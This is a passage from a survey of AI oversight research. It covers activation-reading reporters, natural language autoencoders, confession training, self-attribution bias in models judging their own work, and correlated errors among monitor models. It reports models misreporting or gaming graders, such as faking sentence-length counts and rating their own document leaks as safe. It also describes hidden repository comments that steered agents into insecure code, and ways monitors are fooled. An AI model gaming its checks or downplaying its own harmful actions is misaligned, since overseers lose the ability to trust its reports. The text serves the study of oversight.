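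### When the conversation already contains the answer

As Singh and colleagues found with self-reports, the input text alone can be enough to answer a question about activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* for existing tests of the oracles' predecessors. In these tests, the target reads a text that mentions, say, the United States, and the reporter has to name that country's currency from the target's activations. Li and colleagues compared a trained reporter with an ordinary copy of the same model that got the text and the question but no activations.

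| Model | Trained reporter, with activations | Ordinary model, text only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 68% |

The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and passed the reconstruction to an ordinary model. The ordinary model did about as well as the trained reporter on most types of question, so the reporter could be recovering the text and answering from general knowledge. In a further experiment, they gave the reporter and the target different knowledge. When the reporter knew something the target did not, it tended to answer from its own knowledge.

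An oracle that was better at security than the coding agent could badly mislead the company. It might recognise login code in the agent's activations, infer for itself that the permission step was missing, and wrongly report that the agent had noticed.

The secret-word tests are much less open to this objection, because the word appears nowhere in the text. They are good evidence that oracles can extract something from activations, but it is less clear whether oracles extract enough to help with ordinary behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a test in which a predictor model reads a transcript and a claim about how the target would have behaved under changed conditions, then estimates whether the claim is true. Some predictors could also consult activation oracles or similar tools up to five times. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of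 interpretability research, predictors with these tools did no better than those that only read the transcript.

The test left out methods that change activations to see what happens. Its designers also acknowledge that anyone with access to the target could run the changed version. They treat prediction as a measure of whether an explanation is good, and the tools added nothing by that measure.

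### Whether a model is its own best interpreter

Activation oracles start as copies of their targets, on the assumption that a model is well placed to read its own activations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested the assumption by training different models to explain the same target, Llama 3.1 8B. They set three tasks:

- Describe what kind of text activates a given feature. If the feature responds to Tokyo, Paris and New York, a good answer is "city names".
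- Predict how the target's output would change if someone replaced part of its activations with those from another prompt.
- Predict how its answer would change if someone deleted part of the prompt, such as a hint.

For the last two tasks, the researchers got the right answers by making the change and running the target. For the first, they used descriptions from existing software. These answers make a stronger answer key than the text of a conversation, because much of it depends on what the target does.

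The target generally explained itself better than the other models could, even larger ones. The two columns show results for the first task, both out of 100. One is a judge model's rating of how closely the descriptions of new features matched the reference descriptions. The other shows how well the explainer's descriptions of whole activations, which it hadn't trained on, predicted where similar activations would occur.

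| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after training to align its activations with the target's | 74.1 | 33.8 |

Singh and colleagues reply that this pattern follows from the architecture. A model already works in its own activations, while another model must first learn to translate them. They see no reason to call this advantage introspection. The results in the table support their argument considerably. The earlier version of Llama did just as well despite not being the target, and the 70B model improved sharply once it had help with translation. Li, Guo and colleagues themselves report that similar models explain each other better.

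Other evidence doesn't depend on reading activations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether models' explanations of their own answers helped other models predict their behaviour. These explanations helped more than ones written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer, even when that model was stronger. The predictors saw only text, so a shared system of activations couldn't have helped them read it. But a model that favours certain considerations may mention the same ones when it explains itself, without inspecting anything. Its explanations would still be useful to an overseer.

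For a company choosing a reporter, the main practical lesson of the dispute is to start with a copy or close relative of the target, though the copy's reports can still be false. A more direct approach is to check whether a report depends on the internal state it describes. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) uses simple internal signals that allow this check, and finds that fine-tuning can produce reports that depend on them. Those signals are far simpler than the internal states involved in noticing a security hole.

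### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

All of these reporters need an answer key. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried to do without one. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two models adapted from the target. The verbaliser receives an activation and describes it in a few short phrases. The reconstructor sees only those phrases and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the error as small as possible on average:

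error = |*h* − *R*(*z*)|²

where *h* is the activation, *z* is the verbaliser's description of it and *R*(*z*) is what the reconstructor makes of the description. The reconstructor learns from the error directly, and the verbaliser gets a higher reward when the error is smaller.

According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, nobody can check a description of an activation directly, because nobody knows what the activation really encodes. Anthropic therefore counts a description as good if the activation can be accurately reconstructed from it.

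A false description can also let the reconstructor rebuild the activation. Suppose the verbaliser writes "the author is worried about a deadline" whenever the coding agent has removed a safeguard, and "the author is relaxed" whenever it hasn't. The reconstructor can learn which sentence goes with which activation and rebuild both perfectly, though neither sentence is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general point that good reconstruction shows that the words contain enough information to identify the activation, which can be the case even when the description is wrong.

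Both models first train on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation, and a penalty then discourages the verbaliser from departing from the style of those summaries. This keeps the text from becoming a code that only the two models can read. It also keeps the English fluent, which helps readers somewhat but makes mistakes harder to spot.

Šekrst and Geld report that NLAs for three Claude models captured about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in activations. On this scale, always guessing the average activation scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100. Each NLA reads a single layer, so it can't describe anything that appears only in other layers.

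Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, split the descriptions from four publicly released NLAs into separate claims and had a judge model compare each claim with the text that the target had been reading. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. The descriptions were still informative, since a model that saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

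One example shows how both can be true. The target had read that the singer Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly identified the text as giving someone's real name, but the names in it, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell, were all wrong.

An unsupported claim may still be true, since the target might have been planning something that doesn't appear in the text. But invented names are false, and training didn't remove such errors. Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

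They also found that the reward can ignore true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, each with length 1. The best reconstruction from a given description has an average error of

2 − 2|*μ*|

where *μ* is the average of the activations that fit the description. With no description, the four directions cancel out, *μ* is 0 and the error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but right and left also cancel out, so the error is still 2. The verbaliser gains nothing from a statement that is true and informative.

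An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" now helps tell them apart. In tests on three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth of unsupported claims. The reward still depends on recovering activations, so it can favour an unsupported claim that helps recover them.

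Denamganaï (2026), in an October draft titled *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked whether someone could use an NLA's description to tell a true account of an activation from a false one. He used the NLA's own reconstructor in place of a person, since it should be unusually well suited to the task. It ranked the true account above accounts of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the rival account differed from the true one in a single false claim, it ranked the true one higher only 60.2 per cent of the time, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 35 such cases.

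Denamganaï treated the NLA's own description as the true account, but Lek and colleagues' findings suggest that this gives the NLA too much credit. He also tested only one NLA, and only on claims that could be checked against the conversation. An overseer would care more about claims that can't be checked this way, such as those about what the model intended. He points out that nobody can label those claims true or false without first solving the latent-knowledge problem or assuming it away.

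Still, the descriptions are not arbitrary. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted activations, as in "king − man + woman". At the best position, 80 to 87 per cent of the NLAs' descriptions included the word that completed the analogy, and almost none included the subtracted word. Given the difference between a secret-keeping model's activations and those of the original model, the NLAs recovered the secret word for most of the models. They were worse than the best existing methods at detecting models that had learned to give harmful advice.

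According to Munigety's *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes in a description are more reliable than specific details, and that claims that recur at neighbouring words are more reliable than those that appear once.

The most convincing results come from checking a description against the target's behaviour. When Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, an NLA's description indicated that Claude planned to end on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the planned word in the description to "mouse", rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such a test shows a causal connection but warn against reading more into it. If an NLA's description indicates that a model believes it is being tested, the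 underlying state might only track how artificial the prompt looks.

### Paying for an honest confession

The company may care more about what its agent did than about the agent's activations. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to admit misbehaviour. After the model answers a request, it receives another message requesting a confession, in which it must list the instructions it should have followed, say whether it followed each one, and mention anything it was unsure about.

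A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. This score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated. According to the ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, which shares its title with OpenAI's paper, the researchers asked for confessions in 25 per cent of the training.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote sentences of the wrong length and put "(12)" or "(18)" after them, which might have fooled a careless grader. In its confession, the model reported that the counts were wrong.

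OpenAI reports a false-negative rate of 4.4 per cent across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. This is the share of all cases in which the model both broke an instruction and failed to confess, whereas a monitor's detection rate is based only on cases with a violation. Particle News' *OpenAI tests confession channel to get AI models to admit misbehavior* gives the average probability of a confession as 74.3 per cent, with at least 50 per cent in 11 of the 12 sets of tests. If the average is the probability of confessing after a violation, the model did not confess to about a quarter of its violations. That would be consistent with the 4.4 per cent figure if the model misbehaved in about one case in six.

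OpenAI also tested rewarding both the answers and the confessions with a weak grader that the model could fool. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, so their true quality fell, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth, with evidence, is usually easier than inventing a story that will satisfy the grader.

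That explanation works best when an admission is easy to verify, such as one about the number of words in a sentence. A contributor to the online discussion *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* agrees that the method can reveal things a person would have missed, as long as models are bad at predicting which lies would succeed. But if the model reports "this is fine", the grader can check the claim only by checking the original work, which may be too hard. A grader that can't find the hole in the login patch will give full marks to a confession that doesn't mention it. The training then rewards reporting what the grader would accept as true, as it did with the reporter in the vault example.

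OpenAI found that most of the missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised its mistake. A coding agent that removed the permission step without understanding what it did wouldn't know it had anything to confess.

### What to do with a report that finds nothing

A trained reporter is another model that can be wrong, so the company has to validate it too. The company would need planted cases to measure the reporter's detection and false alarm rates, and a text-only comparison to check whether the activations contribute anything. It would also have to repeat at least some of this work when the agent changes. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that an NLA usually remained accurate on lightly fine-tuned versions of its target, but reconstruction got noticeably worse for the largest of their four models.

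That work can still be worth doing, because a report may point to something people can confirm without trusting the reporter. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English speakers in another language. NLA descriptions suggested that the model was treating these users as Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated and found faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts but not the replies. The data would have been faulty even if the descriptions had contained many errors.

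A report that finds no problem gives people nothing specific to check. If the company merges the login patch because the reporter indicates that the agent noticed no problem with it, the reporter is the final layer that nothing checks for that patch. The company is relying on how often the reporter caught planted problems, and hoping that any problem in this patch would have looked similar.

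## A model checking its own actions

When the company's software asks the coding agent whether its own patch is safe, the check is circular because the same weights produce both the patch and the judgment. If the company pastes the patch into a new conversation with the same model, the second conversation checks the first, but nothing checks the second.

The company could also ask for a rating in the conversation where the agent wrote the patch, either in the next message or in the same request as the patch. The model and the patch are the same each time, so one might expect the same rating.

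### Easier marks for work just done

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) compared these ways of asking in ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest from August 2025. They define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the layout of the conversation implies that the model took it than when the same action appears in the user's message in a fresh conversation.

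For code correctness, the models wrote patches for SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and rated them from 0 to 10. Each problem comes with tests that show whether a patch works, so the researchers had known answers. These are the results for GPT-5 rating its own patches:

| Where GPT-5 rated the patch | AUROC | Pairs of a working and a failing patch in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
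| Fresh conversation | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| Following turn | 0.92 | 8 in 100 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 11 in 100 |

The ratings became less able to separate working patches from failing ones because they rose more for the failing patches. If every rating had risen by one point, the order would have stayed the same and so would the AUROC.

In another test, Khullar and colleagues hid comments in the project files that encouraged insecure code and appeared to come from the project's maintainers. They kept only the patches in which a model had followed these comments, so every approval was a mistake. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation implied that the monitor had written it. A fivefold increase could mean a rise from 1 to 5 per cent or from 15 to 75 per cent, and the second would be much worse for the company.

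They also tested models that could leak confidential documents by email. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked the documents itself. Such reversals were occasional, but they happened five to ten times as often as reversals in the opposite direction. An earlier workshop paper, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, found a milder version of this effect. After researchers forced models to click a phishing link, the models rated the click as 20 per cent less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

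### What sets the bias off

A model's leniency toward its own work doesn't seem to come from knowing that the work is its own, because telling it so has little effect. Khullar and colleagues showed models insecure patches in fresh conversations and varied only the stated author. The average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody.

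Whether the model really produced the action matters more. Khullar and colleagues put one model's patches into another model's earlier turn, as if the second model had written them, and repeated this for many pairs of models. Ratings rose mainly when the same model had written and judged the patch. They infer that models recognise their own answers in some way. Recognition doesn't explain every shift, because ratings also changed in some computer-use scenarios that none of the models had produced.

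When the researchers varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the risk of a patch, its bias didn't change consistently. Longer reasoning sometimes weakened the bias, perhaps because the conversation then looked less like the one in which the model had written the patch.

The bias may arise partly because a model's earlier words influence its later judgements in general. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) inserted "Yes" or "No" as a model's own answer to a question such as "Is chess a sport?" and then asked a different question about chess. In 22 open-weight models, the inserted answer shifted the next one. Removing a single direction from the activations left at most 17 per cent of the shift. But the models hadn't chosen the first answer, so this effect can't explain why the bias is strongest for actions they took themselves. The questions also weren't about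 safety.

### Why stored examples flatter a self-monitor

Developers usually test a monitor on stored cases, because they can label the cases once and reuse them. But most of the problems with self-monitoring arise when a model judges a patch it has just written, and tests on stored patches don't reproduce that condition.

When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even in the following-turn and same-turn formats. A developer who saw only that result might conclude that a follow-up question works as well as a fresh conversation. GPT-5 scored 0.92 and 0.89 on its own patches, but the comparison is imperfect because the two results come from different judges and differ in whether the judge wrote the patches. The tests across many pairs of models are better evidence that authorship matters.

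The company could also set the wrong threshold. Suppose it blocks every patch that the agent rates below 6 for safety. In the stored test, the agent gives a patch without the permission step a 4, so the company blocks it. If the agent has just written the same patch and gives it a 7, the company merges it.

Planting bad patches, as in the scheme based on Rahman's contract, doesn't solve this if the company's staff write them. The company would have to get the agent to write bad patches itself and rate them in the same conversation, much as Khullar and colleagues did with the hidden comments. For its confessions, OpenAI also questioned a model about its own work in a following turn, but it tested them on answers the model had just given.

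One reader of the online summary, *self attribution bias when ai monitors go easy on themselves*, doubted that the correctness ratings meant much, because most models seemed to rate GPT-5's patches below those of the smaller GPT-5-nano. That is a reason not to rank models by these ratings, but it is less of a problem for the main finding, which compares ratings of the same patch.

### Preferring one's own style

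Researchers had already found that models judging texts show self-preference, which *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines as rating one's own text above others that human readers consider equally good. The models in the study could recognise their own writing more often than they would by chance. When the researchers fine-tuned models to be better or worse at recognising it, self-preference rose or fell too.

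A model may also prefer its own answer because the answer is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) gives the example of a strong model that always beats a weak rival and is right to choose itself every time. Judges also make mistakes on hard questions, whoever wrote the answers. Measured against a baseline for those mistakes, only 51 per cent of the self-preference findings remained statistically significant. Khullar and colleagues cite *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) as evidence that the harm from self-preference occurs mostly when the judge itself is wrong.

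Self-preference would matter if the company asked its agent to choose between its own patch and another model's. It can't explain self-attribution bias, because moving a patch to a new conversation doesn't change the patch's style.

### Failing to correct one's own errors

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, studied whether a model corrects a mistake when nobody asks it to check. He inserted an error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, and let the model continue. He then calculated

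blind spot = 1 − (*m* / *u*)

where *m* is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer after an error in its own turn, and *u* is the share when the same error comes from the user. If a model recovers from 80 per cent of the user's errors but only 30 per cent of its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.3/0.8, or 62.5 per cent. A model that recovers from neither has no blind spot in this sense, because it may simply not know the answer.

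The average blind spot across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training was 64.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4 per cent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average by 89.3 per cent, so the models often had the knowledge needed to correct the error. Tsui attributes the problem to the example replies used in training, most of which contain no corrections. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced the blind spot by 76 per cent.

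This self-correction blind spot differs from self-attribution bias, though both make a model treat an error differently when it appears in its own turn. Tsui planted the errors and still found a large effect, whereas self-attribution bias often vanished when the model hadn't written the patch. Khullar and colleagues also asked their models for a rating, so the models didn't need another prompt to start checking. Training an agent to say "Wait" more often may therefore not stop it from rating its own patches too highly.

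### Tests on models from 2026

Anthropic relies on Claude models to review records of what other Claude models did, so favouritism would affect its safety tests. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a test in which models scored an agent that sometimes did something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions. The prompt attributed the agent's work either to Claude or to another company's model, but a small Claude model that wasn't among the judges had produced all of it.

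Claude Opus 4.6 favoured work labelled as Claude's by less than 0.2 points out of ten. An earlier version of Mythos Preview favoured it by less than 0.1, which Anthropic couldn't distinguish from zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still showed noticeable favouritism in three of four versions of the test.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, had Claude Opus 4.6 criticise an earlier verdict and then decide again. In each of seven tests, Claude's accuracy differed by at most 0.8 percentage points between prompts that described the verdict as its own and prompts that described it as another model's.

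These results are consistent with the earlier finding that a stated author makes little difference. Both tests changed only the label, so they don't show whether a 2026 model is still lenient towards a patch it has just written.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) came closer by varying the conversation. (This is not the Song who tested whether models know their temperature.) Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 samples, a mix of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and five errors were then planted in each. The same model reviewed the samples in four ways. The F1 score below combines the share of errors found with the share of the reviewer's findings that were correct.

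| Review | Planted errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| New session, with only the finished piece | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, with the original request | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, two reviews | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Review in a new session clearly beat only repeated review in the same session. Song had first reported a clear advantage over a single review too, but withdrew that claim after finding it rested on one favourable run and on records he couldn't verify. The reviews were also in different languages, Korean in the old session and English in the new ones.

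This is weak evidence against self-attribution bias in Opus 4.6 because the errors were planted. The model was reviewing mistakes it hadn't made, and Khullar and colleagues would expect little bias in that case.

### What a fresh conversation can and can't repair

Moving the patch to a new conversation is still the obvious remedy for self-attribution bias, and Khullar and colleagues consider it relatively easy. It takes somewhat more computation than a follow-up question, which can reuse work the model has already done on the conversation. The company would also need to include the original request so that the judge can notice that nobody asked to remove the permission step.

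The new conversation doesn't give the model any new knowledge. If the agent removed a function because it didn't know that the function checked permissions, a fresh copy won't know either. Tsui took real errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the same models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. They may have been able to recognise some of the errors they missed. Even so, the result is a reason not to expect an AUROC of 0.99 beyond the coding problems that produced it.

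A fresh session reviewed the draft of Song's own paper and found 15 errors, including numbers that didn't match between the abstract and the tables. It missed that 7 of the 15 references had wrong or invented author names. Another fresh session, given the task of checking the references, found those. A fresh session may need to be told where to look, and it can't confirm that an author exists without a source outside the model.

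Errors can also accumulate when an agent judges each change before starting the next. In a pilot with only three runs of each arrangement, *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) compared the agent's own verdicts with a separate measure of progress. A substantial share of the changes the agent accepted had made no improvement or made things worse, and its results declined after an early peak. The decline was slower when a stronger model was the judge.

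A model reviewing its own answers can be too harsh as well as too lenient. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), one model answered questions, a reviewer accepted or rejected each answer, and the first model could then revise it. Self-review caught the largest share of errors, but it also rejected 18 of the correct answers (35 per cent). This did little damage only because the model repeated its answer in 15 of those cases. In the other 3, it changed a right answer to a wrong one.

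Only 15 per cent of the self-reviewer's rejections led to a repair. A reviewer from a different model family might not share the first model's gaps. It caught fewer errors, but 43 per cent of its rejections led to a repair.

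## A second model checking the first

A second model didn't write the coding agent's patch, so self-attribution bias should be much less of a problem. But the company still needs to know how many of the holes missed by one monitor would be caught by another.

Suppose the company has two monitors that each miss 10 per cent of bad patches, and it blocks any patch that either of them flags. A bad patch then gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, that happens to 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent of bad patches. More generally, when both monitors have the same miss rate *m*,

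share of bad patches that both miss = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are independent. With *m* at 0.1 and *ρ* at 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5 per cent. The second monitor still removes nearly half of the misses, but an independent one would have removed nine tenths. Once the first monitor has missed a patch, the second misses it 55 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent.

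Blocking a patch when either monitor flags it also produces more false alarms. If each monitor flags 10 per cent of harmless patches, two independent monitors together flag 19 per cent, and two with a correlation of 0.5 flag 14.5 per cent. Calculations like these can show when an added monitor helps, but *ρ* has to be measured for real models.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. On the first set, with 71 models, guessing would produce the same wrong answer a third of the time, but the average pair did so 60 per cent of the time. On the second, with 349 models, the figures were 12.7 per cent for guessing and 42 per cent for the models.

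Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often. But choosing models from different developers doesn't guarantee that they will make different errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

Monitors usually assess work they didn't produce, much like what researchers call a judge, a model that grades or compares answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and scored them against the majority view of 100 people. A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0 per cent of the time, while the best single judge scored 71.8 per cent. Kohli estimates that nine judges with the same individual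 error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94 per cent.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, which is much better than any one of them alone but far from the near-certainty that nine independent votes would give.

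Kohli summarises this with an effective number of judges:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Here *ρ* was 0.391, so nine judges counted as 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the number above 1/*ρ*, or about 2.6.

The test may exaggerate the problem somewhat. Kohli chose many sentences that people disagree about, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most of the 100 people did not choose. Whether a login patch lets one user open another's account is less open to interpretation. However, Kohli found a similar effective number, 2.0, when the judges had to pick the better of two answers.

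In September, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim made the same kind of measurement with newer models (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026). The results below are for 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test in which one answer in each pair is known to be better.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Average error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
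| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three frontier judges come from different companies, yet they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent errors would predict. The mixed panel has the highest effective number in the table, but its majority vote was less accurate than that of the three frontier judges, because nearly half of its votes came from much weaker models. Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number describes how much independent information the votes contain and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

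Models share errors in very different subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked models for rough numerical estimates and found an average error correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with less weight on extreme cases. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of the correlation.

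*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Human forecasters will also be wrong together when an event surprises everyone, but the paper cites typical correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among them.

Sometimes the source of a shared error is easy to identify. Soumik (*Judging the Judges*, 2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people preferred the formatted answer 57 per cent of the time on average. Four of the judges, from Google, Anthropic and Meta, preferred it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. A neatly formatted write-up that helps the agent's patch get past one of these judges will probably help it get past another.

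### Whether capable models share more errors

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to share more errors, even when they came from different developers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that allows for accuracy. This is necessary because two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on at least 81 per cent of questions even if their errors are independent. Their measure is

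similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models, the more similar their mistakes.

They also found that judges give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Qwen2.5 72B approved 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B and 67 per cent of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the test, Llama scored 51 per cent and the smaller Qwen 41 per cent.

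Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that models may fail together because some questions are hard. Suppose two monitors each miss 55 per cent of the hardest 18 per cent of bad patches and catch all the others. Even if their misses among the hard patches are independent, each monitor misses about 10 per cent of all bad patches and both miss about 5.4 per cent. Across all bad patches, their misses have a correlation of about 0.5, due entirely to the difficulty of the hard patches.

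Jo and colleagues reanalysed the question sets that Kim and colleagues had used and estimated the difficulty of each question. After they accounted for difficulty, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But they note that they had to estimate difficulty from the models' answers, so a question that every model fails because of similar training looks like a hard question. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed to share almost no errors beyond what difficulty explained, but shared errors among them reappeared when other companies' models were added to the analysis. They conclude that they can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

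The reason the two monitors' misses are correlated doesn't affect how many bad patches get past both, because the formula uses the total correlation. It does matter when the company chooses its second monitor. If similar training causes the shared misses, a model with different training should help, but if some holes are just hard to see, that model may miss them too.

Hossain and colleagues tried to separate the two by measuring difficulty with the small open-weight judges. The average correlation between frontier judges on RewardBench hardly changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. This is some evidence for a cause other than difficulty, although different questions may be difficult for small and large models. In an exception to the trend, on a second set of questions, about safety, three Gemini models shared about as many of their errors as the small models did (0.32 compared with 0.29).

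Capable monitors make fewer errors, so a higher correlation doesn't make them a worse choice overall. Based on the RewardBench averages that Hossain and colleagues report, two small judges would both be wrong on about 16 per cent of the pairs, and two frontier judges on about 5.5 per cent. A frontier judge and a small one would do slightly better, at about 4.8 per cent, because the correlation between them is only 0.07. But they would disagree on about 35 per cent of the pairs, compared with 11 per cent for two frontier judges, and someone would have to settle every disagreement.

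### Correcting the count with known answers

At the end of a month, the company may want to know how many of the agent's patches were bad. It can't just count the flags, because some are false alarms and some bad patches have no flag. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use the following relation:

flag rate = false alarm rate + (detection rate − false alarm rate) × true rate

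Rearranging it gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose the monitor flags 5 per cent of the patches and has a false alarm rate of 2 per cent. If its detection rate is 80 per cent, the true rate of bad patches is 0.03 / 0.78, or 3.8 per cent. If its detection rate is 40 per cent, the true rate is 0.03 / 0.38, or 7.9 per cent. The number of flags is the same in both cases, but the second has about twice as many bad patches.

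The detection rate has to be measured on cases with known answers. If programmers plant 20 bad patches and the monitor catches 12, the measured rate is 60 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 40 to 80 per cent. When bad patches are rare, the false alarm rate matters just as much. With 80 per cent detection, raising the false alarm rate from 1 to 4 per cent lowers the estimate from 5.1 to 1.3 per cent.

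The correction also applies only to the total. With 40 per cent detection and 1,000 patches, the company would learn that about 79 were bad, but not which ones.

Shen and colleagues wanted better estimates from a small number of human labels. They use the labels to set a plausible range for the judge's detection rate and another for its false alarm rate. They then use all the verdicts to estimate both rates and the true rate together, keeping the two error rates within their ranges. The term "boundedly bad" refers to these limits on the judge's errors. In their tests, the method reduced average squared error by up to about 9 per cent compared with similar methods. A version that treated confident and unconfident verdicts separately reduced it by up to about 30 per cent compared with the best alternative.

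Shen and colleagues acknowledge that if the ranges are wrong, the estimate will be too. For instance, if the monitor catches 80 per cent of planted holes but only 40 per cent of those the agent leaves by accident, the company will report about half the true number.

### How many known answers a judge can replace

Checking patches by hand is expensive, so the company might hope to use the monitor's verdicts in place of most of the known answers. For example, the monitor grades 10,000 patches and passes 92 per cent of them. Engineers then check 200 of the 10,000 and find that 90 per cent are safe, whereas the monitor passed 93 per cent. The monitor overstated the safe share of the sample by 3 percentage points, so the company lowers its estimate for all 10,000 from 92 to 89 per cent.

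Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much any such method can save. With the best weighting of the engineers' and the monitor's results, and an unlimited supply of free verdicts,

share of known answers saved = *r*²

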